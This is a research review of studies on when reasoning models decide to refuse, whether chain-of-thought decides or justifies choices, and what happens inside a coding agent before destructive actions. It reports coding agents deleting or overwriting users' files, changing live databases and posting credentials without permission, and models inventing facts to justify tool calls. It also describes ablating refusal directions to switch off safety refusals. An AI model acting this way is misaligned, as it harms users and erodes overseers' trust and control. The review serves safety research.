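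*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) uses a better control, comparing a moral direction with one computed from histories that were favorable but unrelated to morality. This helps rule out that the model was responding to anything pleasant. The moral direction changed the odds of a moral choice more than the control direction did in 15 of 16 comparisons. Moral content can therefore influence what a model chooses to do, even if OLMo-3's refusals depend little on it.

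## Resampling studies of where a reasoning model decides to refuse

Unlike a chat model that answers at once, a reasoning model doesn't have to lean toward refusing or complying before its first word. It could decide as it finishes reading the request, during its chain of thought, or at the handover from the chain to the answer. If it decides before the chain starts, the written deliberation can explain the decision but not change it. If it decides at the handover, the decision may not depend on what it has just written.

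### The spread of outcomes

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) resampled four open models to find where they decide to refuse. DeepSeek taught two of them, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to reason by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 texts from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies.

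The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For their first test, they added 500 borderline prompts because some models refused almost everything in the original set. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers for each chain. An automated judge scored every answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for full and detailed compliance.

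The test compares the standard deviation of the scores for all 25 answers to a prompt with the standard deviation for only the answers that follow a particular chain. Suppose a model writes two chains for a prompt, with the same number of answers after each, and every answer after one chain scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The mean is 0.5 and each score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation for the prompt is 0.5. The standard deviation for either chain is 0 because its scores are identical. In this example the chain determines the outcome. If the chain made no difference, both chains would lead to a similar mixture of 0s and 1s.

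| Model | Average score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain reduced the average spread in every model, but part of that reduction comes from how the spread is calculated. If one answer out of 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the overall spread is about 0.20, while the average within the five chains is only 0.08, even if the odd answer was pure luck. The halving in the two R1 models is therefore not conclusive by itself, but the 93 percent fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way. Each model also had some prompts with a spread near 0.5 given the prompt and near 0 given the chain. Luck would almost never produce this pattern, so on those prompts, at least,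 the model had not decided whether to refuse before it began to reason.

In the R1 models, about half of the spread in scores remained after the reasoning chain was complete. Some of it probably reflects differences in how detailed the compliant answers were, since the score counts detail and persuasiveness as well as refusal. The rest would mean that these models can still either refuse or comply after they finish reasoning.

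On most prompts, GPT-OSS-20B gave the same outcome every time. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, the model could still have decided during its reasoning rather than before it, since reasoning can reach the same conclusion in every run, just as a person who adds up the same bill twice can get the same total.

### One sentence or many

To find out when the outcome settled, the researchers sampled 32 prompts for each of two models from those where the chain of thought clearly determined whether the model refused. They cut each chain after its first sentence, its second and so on, and had the model finish ten times from every cut. They counted the outcome as settled once all ten runs ended the same way.

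In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this often happened after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes converged gradually over the course of the chain.

The researchers then gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B several opening sentences and had it continue 15 times from each. Openings close in meaning led to opposite outcomes. For one request, the average score was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another. The same two openings produced averages of 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1 and may have inherited the same associations between openings and outcomes, but the researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

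This looks like a reflex accompanied by text, since the request was equally dangerous whichever opening came first, and the model had not yet written a reason for or against helping. The openings did differ somewhat. Most that led to refusal presented the request as somebody else's, while most that led to compliance took up the task as the model's own. That difference could matter to a deliberating agent, since noticing that somebody has asked for something makes it easier to ask whether to help. But the model picks its opening partly at random, so on these prompts a chance choice of phrasing decided whether it helped with a crime.

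Gradual convergence is closer to what deliberation should look like, although looking up a rule could produce the same curve. In the published examples of clearly harmful requests, GPT-OSS-20B wrote a few sentences that said a policy disallowed the request and concluded that it must refuse. The contrast with the R1 model may also be smaller than it seems, because the curves plot position as a fraction of the chain and the R1 model's published chains are much longer. A decision that takes three sentences would look sudden in a long chain and gradual in a short one.

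Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the contrast, because a model that imitates another's reasoning could learn the form of deliberation without its full function. They cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of size, since one model has 8 billion parameters and the other 20 billion.

### Removing refusal from a reasoning model

They also tried the ablation that had switched off refusal in chat models. For each of the four models, they computed one refusal direction from the formatting tokens just before the chain of thought and another from the chain itself. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

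On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, removing the direction from the chain raised the average score to between 0.50 and 0.89, depending on the model. Removing the direction from before the chain raised it to between 0.29 and 0.82. The same method had disabled refusal more reliably in chat models and had reduced their performance less. Here it typically lowered a model's performance on three reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent, and about 40 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs failed to finish after one of the ablations.

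The directions still had a large effect. Removing the direction from the chain cut GPT-OSS-20B's average refusal rate on 487 held-out prompts from 93.4 to 3.5 percent. One would expect the loss of general ability if refusal drew on the model's wider reasoning, but also if the direction was imprecise and carried other information along with refusal. The loss is therefore weak evidence of deliberation.

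### A drop at the end of the chain

A model could also reason toward a refusal and then answer the request anyway. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, describe such a failure at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. They trained a probe on activations at the last token before the answer, using harmful requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the chain of thought to get a refusal score between 0 and 1 for each token.

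In models that did poorly on safety tests, including both R1 models, the score rose and leveled off about as high as in related models that were better aligned. It then fell abruptly in the last few tokens, which are formatting that closes the reasoning chain. In models that did well on the tests, such as the reasoning version of Qwen3, the score fell little or not at all, and in some it rose.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models recognize the harm and intend to refuse until the final moment. The probe cannot fully support the claim about intention. It was trained on refusals of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones, so it may detect harm instead of a coming refusal. If so, a chain that kept discussing a dangerous subject would keep the score high even if the model had never leaned toward refusing. The probe was also trained only on final tokens, so its scores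 are more trustworthy there than in the middle of the chain.

Their interventions give better evidence that the handover matters. They identified attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens, and switching off 3 percent of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. They measured this on harmful requests, so it isn't clear whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones. When they interrupted the reasoning to make the model answer immediately, the score fell less and the model refused more often. Similarly, earlier work found that DeepSeek-R1 models complied with fewer harmful requests when researchers capped their reasoning.

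The ability to refuse seems to have been mostly present before the safety fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B on only 700 safety examples, chosen for the largest falls in the score. Harmful answers on one benchmark dropped from 32 to 5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a model trained on the full set of 40,000. However, their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on 700 random examples, so the choice of examples may have contributed little.

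### A drop at the beginning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied the same two R1 models, along with a third that has 14 billion parameters, and placed the failure at the opposite end of the chain. They compared each one with a chat model from the same pretrained family. From the chat model they derived a refusal vector v for each layer, and they scored the activations h at token t by

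S(t) = average over layers of h(t) · v

The chat model and the reasoning model had fairly close scores while they processed a harmful request. At the first generated token, the chat model's score remained high, but the reasoning model's fell sharply.

This comparison is not quite fair, because a reasoning model can still refuse at the end of its chain of thought. The R1 models nearly always opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright," even in runs that ended in refusal. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score also fell on harmless requests, so the fall does not separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

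When Yang and colleagues forced the chain of thought to begin with the word "Safety," harmful answers fell from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Adding the refusal vectors at the first token worked about as well. One word contains no argument, so its direct effect can't be deliberation, but it may have led the models to reason about safety in the sentences that followed.

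The improvement was partly a general shift toward refusing. A full opening sentence about safety cut harmful answers by a similar amount, but the error rate on a test of mistaken refusals rose from 5.2 to 22.4 percent in the Llama-based model and from 13.2 to 38.0 percent in the Qwen-based one.

Yang and colleagues also estimated which words of the request led the model to open with "Okay." In the reasoning models, the most influential instruction word or formatting token had more than three times the influence of the most influential harmful word. The ratio was about two for the chat models' tendency to open with "Sorry." The reasoning models seem to begin by detecting a task to do, which may help explain why, in several of the behavioral experiments, models used their reasoning for the task instead of the moral question.

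### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers' findings place the loss of refusal at opposite ends of the chain in the same R1 models, but both could be right. The tendency to refuse may weaken as the model starts its chain, recover while it discusses the danger, and weaken again when it moves from the chain to its answer. The measurements also differ. Yang and colleagues compare two models using vectors from a chat model, while Yin and colleagues track changes within one chain using a probe from the reasoning model itself.

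*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* makes this combination more plausible. It measures the distance between the activations of responses that end in refusal and those that end in compliance at each point in the chain of thought. In Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two other models, the distance was large at the first token, smaller through the middle and large again at the end. The outcome is thus easiest to detect at the start and end, where the other papers found their drops.

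The two teams still disagree about which drop in the refusal score leads to harmful answers. Each team reduced harmful answers by intervening where it had found a drop, one at the start of the reasoning and the other at the end. Yang and colleagues also trained a special token, placed at the start, that kept the refusal score higher in the reasoning that followed. Neither team has tested whether this early correction also removes the drop at the handover. If it did, the late failure would be a consequence of the early one.

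The variance results are of limited help. About half of the variance remained in the R1 models after the chain was complete, as one would expect if the handover could still change the outcome. But an even larger share remained in Qwen3-8B, although Yin and colleagues found little or no late drop in a Qwen3 model.

#### What the first token can predict

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also reports that a probe on activations at the first token of the chain ranked a case that ended in refusal above one that ended in compliance 84 to 95 percent of the time. This seems to contradict the finding that the chain can determine the outcome.

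These results mostly do not contradict each other. At the first generated token, a model's activations depend only on the prompt and that token. If two runs of the same prompt both start with "Okay," their activations there are identical, so a probe could not predict which run will end in refusal. The probe can learn which requests a model tends to refuse, but it could not predict the outcomes of individual runs on the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, where the same request led to refusal after some chains of thought and compliance after others.

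Together, the two results suggest that for most requests, what these models write in their reasoning doesn't change whether they refuse, and that it determines the outcome in a minority of cases. An early decision isn't a defect when the right response is obvious, since a person doesn't need to deliberate before declining to help with a murder. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes related early signs for choices other than refusal, such as which action to take, and treats them as a reason to distrust written reasoning.

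### A signal for mismatched reasoning

If the sense that a request is harmful forms before the chain of thought, the chain may serve to confirm or overrule it. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 study of GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, finds three separate directions consistent with this. They represent how harmful the request seems before any reasoning, refusal, and a mismatch between the prompt and the chain of thought.

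Steering along the harm direction shifted the model's behavior smoothly, though strong steering damaged its abilities. The refusal direction best separated refusals from compliances, but steering along it made the model reason endlessly.

The mismatch direction affected whether the model relied on its own reasoning. Weakening it made the model comply abruptly, while strengthening it produced self-doubt and looping reasoning. The researchers also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that looked harmless. On some harmful requests, the model still refused after either this replacement or the weakening alone, but complied when the researchers combined them. They conclude that refusal in this model comes from an intuition about harm, explicit reasoning, and a gate that controls whether the reasoning can override the intuition.

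Such a gate would be a good candidate for an analogue of hesitation, because weakening it makes a harmful answer more likely. It would resemble a person's distrust of an argument for doing something that seemed wrong from the start. It is not known whether the gate is specific to harm. If it responds to any mismatch, it would also react to a chain of thought about the wrong equation in an algebra problem. Comparing the two cases would show how much of the effect depends on harm.

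A study of a medical model also supports the separation between recognizing harm and refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of concern about safety while the model was still reading 11 of 14 requests that it later refused, and none for 20 harmless requests. Signs of explicit refusal appeared mainly once it began to write. In another group of unsafe requests, the model showed the same signs of concern but never formed a refusal and complied.

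### Changes of mind

If a model deliberates, its reasoning should sometimes change sides in a way that affects the outcome. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* looks for such changes by having three other language models label each sentence of a reasoning chain as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of chains changed sides at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of the changes had no significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved the outcome toward the side the reasoning had switched to.

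The difference between the models fits the contrast between gradual and sudden decisions. Qwen3-8B's reasoning changed sides an average of 1.20 times per chain, but only 0.10 of those changes mattered, or about one in twelve. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning changed sides less often, 0.32 times per chain, but a larger share of the changes mattered (0.09 per chain, or more than one in four).

The case for deliberation is therefore strongest for GPT-OSS-20B among the models in these experiments. Whether it refuses is almost fixed once its reasoning is complete, and when the reasoning affects that outcome, the outcome tends to settle gradually. Reblitz-Richardson, who reversed the model's choices by inserting arguments into its reasoning, also contrasts it with Llama-3.1-8B, which commits early. The case is weakest for the R1 models, because their outcome can depend on the wording of one sentence and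 may change again when they move from reasoning to the final answer.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* compares each model's usual response to a prompt with reasoning on and off, using 32 runs for each setting. The usual response stayed the same on 70 to 97 percent of prompts. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B and two other models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more cautious, but no better at telling which requests were dangerous.

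## Tests of whether written reasoning decides or justifies

A probe could often predict at the start of the reasoning that the model would refuse, so the written deliberation may only justify a choice the model has already made. Researchers have also tested this possibility on other decisions, such as whether to use a tool or which way to move in a maze.

A model can choose its answer early in several senses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model stopped partway through its chain of thought could already give the right answer, and whether that answer would stay the same if the model continued to the end. A model can be able to give the right answer long before that answer stops changing. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates both questions from whether the visible steps caused the computation behind the answer.

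The objection is also a causal claim, so an early probe reading alone cannot establish it. Evidence that the choice stayed the same when researchers removed or falsified the reasoning would support it. The objection would be weaker if early leanings often reversed, or if different considerations in the text led to different choices.

### Choices readable before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* studies whether a model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. Its main experiments use two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. Given one run that ended in a tool call and one that did not, a probe on activations from just before the reasoning ranked the tool-call run higher more than 90 percent of the time. This held for all four combinations of model and request set. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning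 and recovered by the end. The early and late readings agreed in over 80 percent of cases.

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, the researchers steered the models with a difference-of-means vector for the two outcomes. They report that this flipped between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the set of requests. At full steering strength, the lowest rate was 11 percent. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

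The reasoning often justified the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. When steered toward a tool call, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. On one set of requests, two language models acting as judges agreed on a category for 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

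Steering against a tool call also tended to lengthen the reasoning. On the same set of requests, average reasoning length in the Qwen3-4B runs that still called the tool rose from 208 tokens to 477. This could be an analogue of conflict, in which the request and the added vector push toward different actions and the model takes longer to choose. But GLM-Z1-9B's reasoning did not lengthen on those requests when it called the tool despite the same steering, and Qwen3-4B's did not lengthen when it was steered toward a tool call but didn't make one.

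The vector's content may explain some of the extra length. The cases without a tool call included ones where the right response was to ask for missing information, so steering toward them may have made the model look for gaps in the request. In one example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The steered model's output questioned whether the state was also needed, ran almost three times as long, and ended with a request for more details. This resembles hesitation in form, although nothing was at risk in the user's request.

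#### Answers held loosely

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar test on five chat models, using yes-or-no questions. The models spotted anachronisms, checked logical deductions, and judged whether sentences about sports were plausible and whether actions were socially acceptable. Cox and colleagues computed a direction for the final answer at the last token before the reasoning.

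On social acceptability, this direction ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case more than 99 percent of the time in every model, compared with 69 to 88 percent on logical deduction. The difference makes sense because a probe can read less in advance when a model needs to work out the answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on logical deduction but changed it by less than 3 points on social acceptability.

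Cox and colleagues then replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20 percent of answers changed. When they instead inserted reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, 52 to 78 percent of answers changed on anachronisms and 10 to 38 percent on social acceptability. They describe this as consistent with an answer that forms before the reasoning but is "held defeasibly," meaning that later text can change it.

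Steering along the early direction flipped more answers than equally strong steering in perpendicular directions. Some of the resulting arguments were coherent but false. One model, for example, produced a defense of "telling on people" that equated it with whistleblowing. Cox and colleagues take such arguments as evidence that steering changed a specific belief and left the ability to reason intact. This is only partly convincing, because coherent false arguments were a minority in a random sample of 200 flipped cases. The language model that classified the reasoning labeled 47 cases as coherent but false, 40 as having true premises but an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow.

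Both steering studies also added their vectors throughout the response, including where the model states its decision. Some answers may therefore have flipped because the vector directly changed the final words, a limitation that Cox and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tested, the early direction predicted answers less well on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They suggest that such a model may decide more as it writes out its reasoning.

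### Answers that follow a hint

People sometimes reason toward a conclusion they already favor for other reasons. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied this in three small models by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model appeared to have given earlier, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. They called a run motivated if the model switched to the hinted option when given the hint, aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer despite the hint. For the probes, they kept only runs whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

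Probes on activations from before the reasoning separated motivated runs from the others with a score of 65 to 82 percent, where guessing would score 50. Such probes told motivated runs from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, could after reading all of the reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B.

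These scores are well below those for tool use. The early probe may also be detecting the model's uncertainty, since a model that doesn't know an answer is presumably easier to sway. That would be less worrying than a plan to rationalize. Mirtaheri and Belkin have not tested whether the features their probes rely on cause the motivated answers.

They also trained probes to recover the hinted option from the model's activations. In one setting with Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, near chance in the middle and 95 percent close to the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probes were also accurate at the end in runs where the model did not follow the hint, so their accuracy there does not prove that the hint decided the answer.

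A user's evident wish to have a folder deleted could act as a similar hint for a coding agent. The agent might then conclude in its reasoning that the files are unimportant, without mentioning the wish. Someone who read only the reasoning could miss the wish's influence, but the paired design would reveal it by comparing the agent's choices with and without the wish.

### Preferences that change along the way

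Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that a model's choice changed much more during reasoning. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in the reasoning before each move, they forced it to choose among four directions. The preferred direction changed an average of 6.0 times before it settled, and the median decision settled 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and 0.92 in the last quarter.

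Some of these changes may be noise. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer after each sentence of reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per chain of reasoning. They treat these reversals as local instability instead of changes of mind. Averaged over their tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32 percent of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to select one of several tools, the answer almost never changed. The early signal for tool use may therefore be strong because reasoning rarely changes this kind of decision.

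Okcu and colleagues also asked the model six questions about its surroundings in the maze at many of the same points. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with any of the six answers changing from right to wrong or wrong to right. The preference can therefore switch several times without the model detecting anything new, so the count of 6.0 is weaker evidence of deliberation than it appears.

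Changing the written reasoning gives better evidence. When Okcu and colleagues combined one maze position with reasoning from another, the model favored the move that went with the reasoning, giving it an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made from that position. They also added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the choice when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 percent of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases. Adding to the activations a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction.

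GPT-OSS-20B's choice depends heavily on what it has written, but less once it strongly prefers one move. As in the refusal experiment with inserted arguments, though, the model may have been following a verdict instead of weighing reasons.

#### Doubts after the answer has settled

Reasoning can affect a model's answer early in a chain and have no effect later. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave models problems in mathematics, logic and science and looked for the sentence at which a model's confidence in its answer rose most. GPT-OSS-20B reached this point after 43 to 68 percent of its reasoning, while a Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13 to 23 percent.

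In GPT-OSS-20B, altering a fifth of the numbers in the text up to that point left the answer unchanged in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when a fifth of the numbers after it were altered. The model often questioned and rechecked its answer in this later text, with little effect on the outcome. Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that a model answered correctly without reasoning, so these figures describe problems where reasoning was needed.

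However, some expressions of doubt do appear to reflect uncertainty inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a second language model that read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer much earlier than the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at a more similar pace. On the recall questions, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realization about half as often per step when the probe was highly confident throughout the response as when it was not. The evidence was mixed on whether the written doubt came before or after the shift inside the model.

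A coding agent that writes "wait, is this folder backed up?" may be hesitating or only sounding hesitant. A researcher could find out which by making the agent decide just before and just after that sentence and comparing the two decisions.

### Deciding whether to act at all

The choice closest in form to hesitation is one where the model can do nothing. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at given moments whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was useful at about 13 percent of those moments, such as when the group had accepted a false claim.

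Before the reasoning began, a probe that predicted the decision from the model's activations scored 0.664, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little to what the topic and wording revealed. The probe's score stayed near that baseline through most of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to decide without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything. So this kind of decision can form during the reasoning or before any text, depending on the version of the model.

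The late score also has a weakness, because the model may have written down its decision by then and the probe could be detecting that text. Mendi and Bent also tested how the reasoning affects behavior. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. They therefore compared runs that kept the first half of the reasoning with runs that had only filler. The real text shifted decisions modestly but reliably toward those the model made with its full reasoning.

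Reasoning made the original Qwen3-8B speak less often, which resembles hesitation. With reasoning, the model spoke at 23.2 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9 percent without it. But it also missed 57.9 percent of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6 percent.

### How an early leaning can be overturned

A probe that reads a model's leaning before it reasons can predict the final choice accurately even if the reasoning regularly prevents harm. Suppose that, in 100 cases, a coding agent initially leans toward deleting a folder in 60 and toward asking the user in 40. Its reasoning then leads it to ask instead of delete in 12 of the 60 cases and changes nothing else. The probe's early reading matches the final choice in 88 percent of cases, but the reasoning has prevented a fifth of the deletions.

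Even in the 88 matching cases, the reasoning may have been able to change the decision. The agent may lean toward deleting because most old folders are disposable, check whether this one is, and find no reason to stop. If it had found the only copy of somebody's files, it might have stopped. People also begin with inclinations, and their deliberation is real if it could change the outcome, even when it doesn't.

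In some small examples, an early leaning was later reversed. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python on which R1 first favored an answer that fit an older version. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent, then shifted when R1's reasoning took into account that the question specified the newer version.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 85 to 100 percent of sampled runs, depending on the instructions and on whether it reasoned. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to identify which option Qwen3-8B leaned toward just before its recommendation. In five of six runs that ended in "drive," the second model's answer was "walk." If these readings are right, Qwen3-8B can override its leaning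 very late, though it seldom did so here. The sample is tiny, and the second model's answers depended strongly on how Jo phrased the question.

To separate a leaning from a decision, an experiment would have to vary both the leaning and the reasoning. Researchers could choose prompts on which a probe detects a clear leaning before the reasoning starts. They would steer the model toward deleting the folder or toward asking, but only at the last token before the reasoning. Partway through the reasoning, they would insert either "there is no backup of this folder" or a neutral sentence of the same length, and resample from there. The sentence about the backup should state only a fact, so that the model has to draw the conclusion itself.

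The table gives invented results, in deletions per 100 runs, for a model whose reasoning decides and one whose reasoning only justifies.

| Early push | Inserted sentence | Reasoning decides | Reasoning justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward deleting | Neutral | 80 | 80 |
| Toward deleting | No backup | 15 | 75 |
| Toward asking | Neutral | 60 | 20 |
| Toward asking | No backup | 10 | 15 |

In the first model, the missing backup matters more than the early push. In the second, the push determines most outcomes, and the later text would presumably explain away the missing backup. A real model could fall anywhere between them. The test should also include a condition with an irrelevant new fact, such as the folder's name, to check that the model doesn't react the same way to any new detail. None of the studies above combines these steps to test a moral choice.

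### How far the results carry over to moral choices

Most of these tasks involve tools, mazes, trivia and science problems rather than moral questions, and the rates could be quite different when somebody might be harmed. The methods can mostly be applied to moral dilemmas, but these often have no agreed answer. *Drop the Act* defines the point of commitment by the correct answer, so its definition would not work in those cases. Okcu and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues compare each forced choice with the model's own final choice, so their approach would still work without an agreed answer.

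The task closest to moral judgment is the social acceptability test, which has items as simple as "keeping things clean." The answer could be predicted almost perfectly before the reasoning was written, and removing the reasoning changed at most 2 percent of answers. This agrees with Madur's finding that reasoning seldom changed verdicts on standard dilemmas. For familiar moral judgments, the written reasoning is therefore probably more a justification of the answer than the way the model reaches it.

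Written reasoning seems to influence decisions more when a model has to act under temptation. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, models chose the wrong option less often after reasoning about the stakes than after restating the situation. Reblitz-Richardson also compared decisions after 512 and 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The decisions differed in 4 of 16 scenarios, and three of those four involved harm to a third party. The changes went in both directions, so the additional reasoning changed some choices but did not reliably improve them.

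Reasoning that looks like deliberation is also a poor guide to how a model reaches moral verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that often interrupts itself with "but wait," reversed 26.9 percent of its moral verdicts after superficial changes to the case. The other models reversed between 12.9 and 21.2 percent. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, how sophisticated a model's stated moral reasoning was did not determine which action it chose. The choice depended mostly on the dilemma, and nearly all the models broke a rule in some dilemmas and followed one in another.

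## A study of an agent's internals before destructive actions

A coding agent that is about to delete someone's files often hasn't received a harmful request it could refuse, so anything that stops it has to arise during the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains an unusually detailed study of a model's internals at that moment. The researchers looked for internal patterns that made the model stop and think, using early versions that behaved recklessly more often than the final one.

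### Rerunning the last step

The researchers started from internal sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the model had taken a hard-to-reverse action without adequate permission or against an explicit instruction. In some, it overwrote another developer's work or deleted files the user hadn't asked it to delete. In others, it changed a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis, or posted private credentials publicly. The researchers cut each session just before the destructive step and resampled from there.

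Real sessions have the advantage that the model seldom seems to treat them as tests. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview suspected an evaluation in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary Claude Code use, or about 0.3 percent. In simulated audits, the model showed such suspicion, internally or in its text, in 7.6 percent of turns.

However, the researchers chose these sessions because they ended badly, so the sample is biased and a rerun may go better by chance. In a related evaluation that cut sessions in the same way, the final Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, each took a destructive action in fewer than half of the reruns. The part of the session before the cut therefore often did not determine the outcome.

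Reasoning before acting generally lowered the rate of destructive actions, and Anthropic suggests it did so by making the risks more salient to the model. But the model did not always reason first, so the researchers looked for what made it more or less likely to reason.

### What made the model pause

They steered the model with many vectors, adding each one at every token. Some vectors represented emotions. Others, called persona vectors, represented character traits and were computed by comparing activations from models instructed to act with different personalities. Three groups of vectors reliably changed how often the model took a destructive action. The approximate sizes in the table were read from charts in *Section 4b*, an online summary of this part of the card.

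| Vectors | Examples | Reasoning before acting | Rate of destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | About 4 points higher |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | About 5 to 6 points lower |
| Careful personas | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | About 5 to 6 points lower |

These effects are small. Each figure is the difference between adding a vector and subtracting it, so if the two had equal and opposite effects, adding a positive-emotion vector alone would raise the rate by only about 2 percentage points.

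Anthropic found the direction of the emotion effects somewhat unexpected. It tentatively explained them by analogy with human psychology, since people in a negative mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. On this account, a relaxed state pushes the model to act immediately, while a frustrated or careful one pushes it to stop and think.

The results fit this account but do not establish that the caution vector reduces destructive actions by making the model reason more. The vector might also have a separate effect, making the model less inclined to run dangerous commands. Researchers could check by steering the model while forcing it to reason in every run, or in none. If the vector then no longer changed how often the model took destructive actions, its original effect would have come from switching the reasoning on.

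#### The same pattern without steering

In sessions without steering, the positive emotion vectors were on average more active than usual before a destructive command, and the negative emotion and careful persona vectors were less active. According to *Section 4b*, the positive emotion vectors rose from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations above the comparison turns over the five actions before the command. The other two groups fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations below the comparison turns.

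If activity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a difference of 0.6 means that a random turn before a destructive command would score higher than a random comparison turn about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is too weak to use as an alarm, but the gradual rise suggests that the model was already inclined to act several steps earlier.

The comparison turns, though, came before harmless responses in which the model stopped to reason, so the two groups differed both in harm and in whether the model paused. The vectors may therefore distinguish acting from thinking instead of harmful from harmless actions. A better comparison would use harmless commands that the model ran without reasoning. If the positive vectors were just as active before those, their activity would only show that the model was proceeding with its task.

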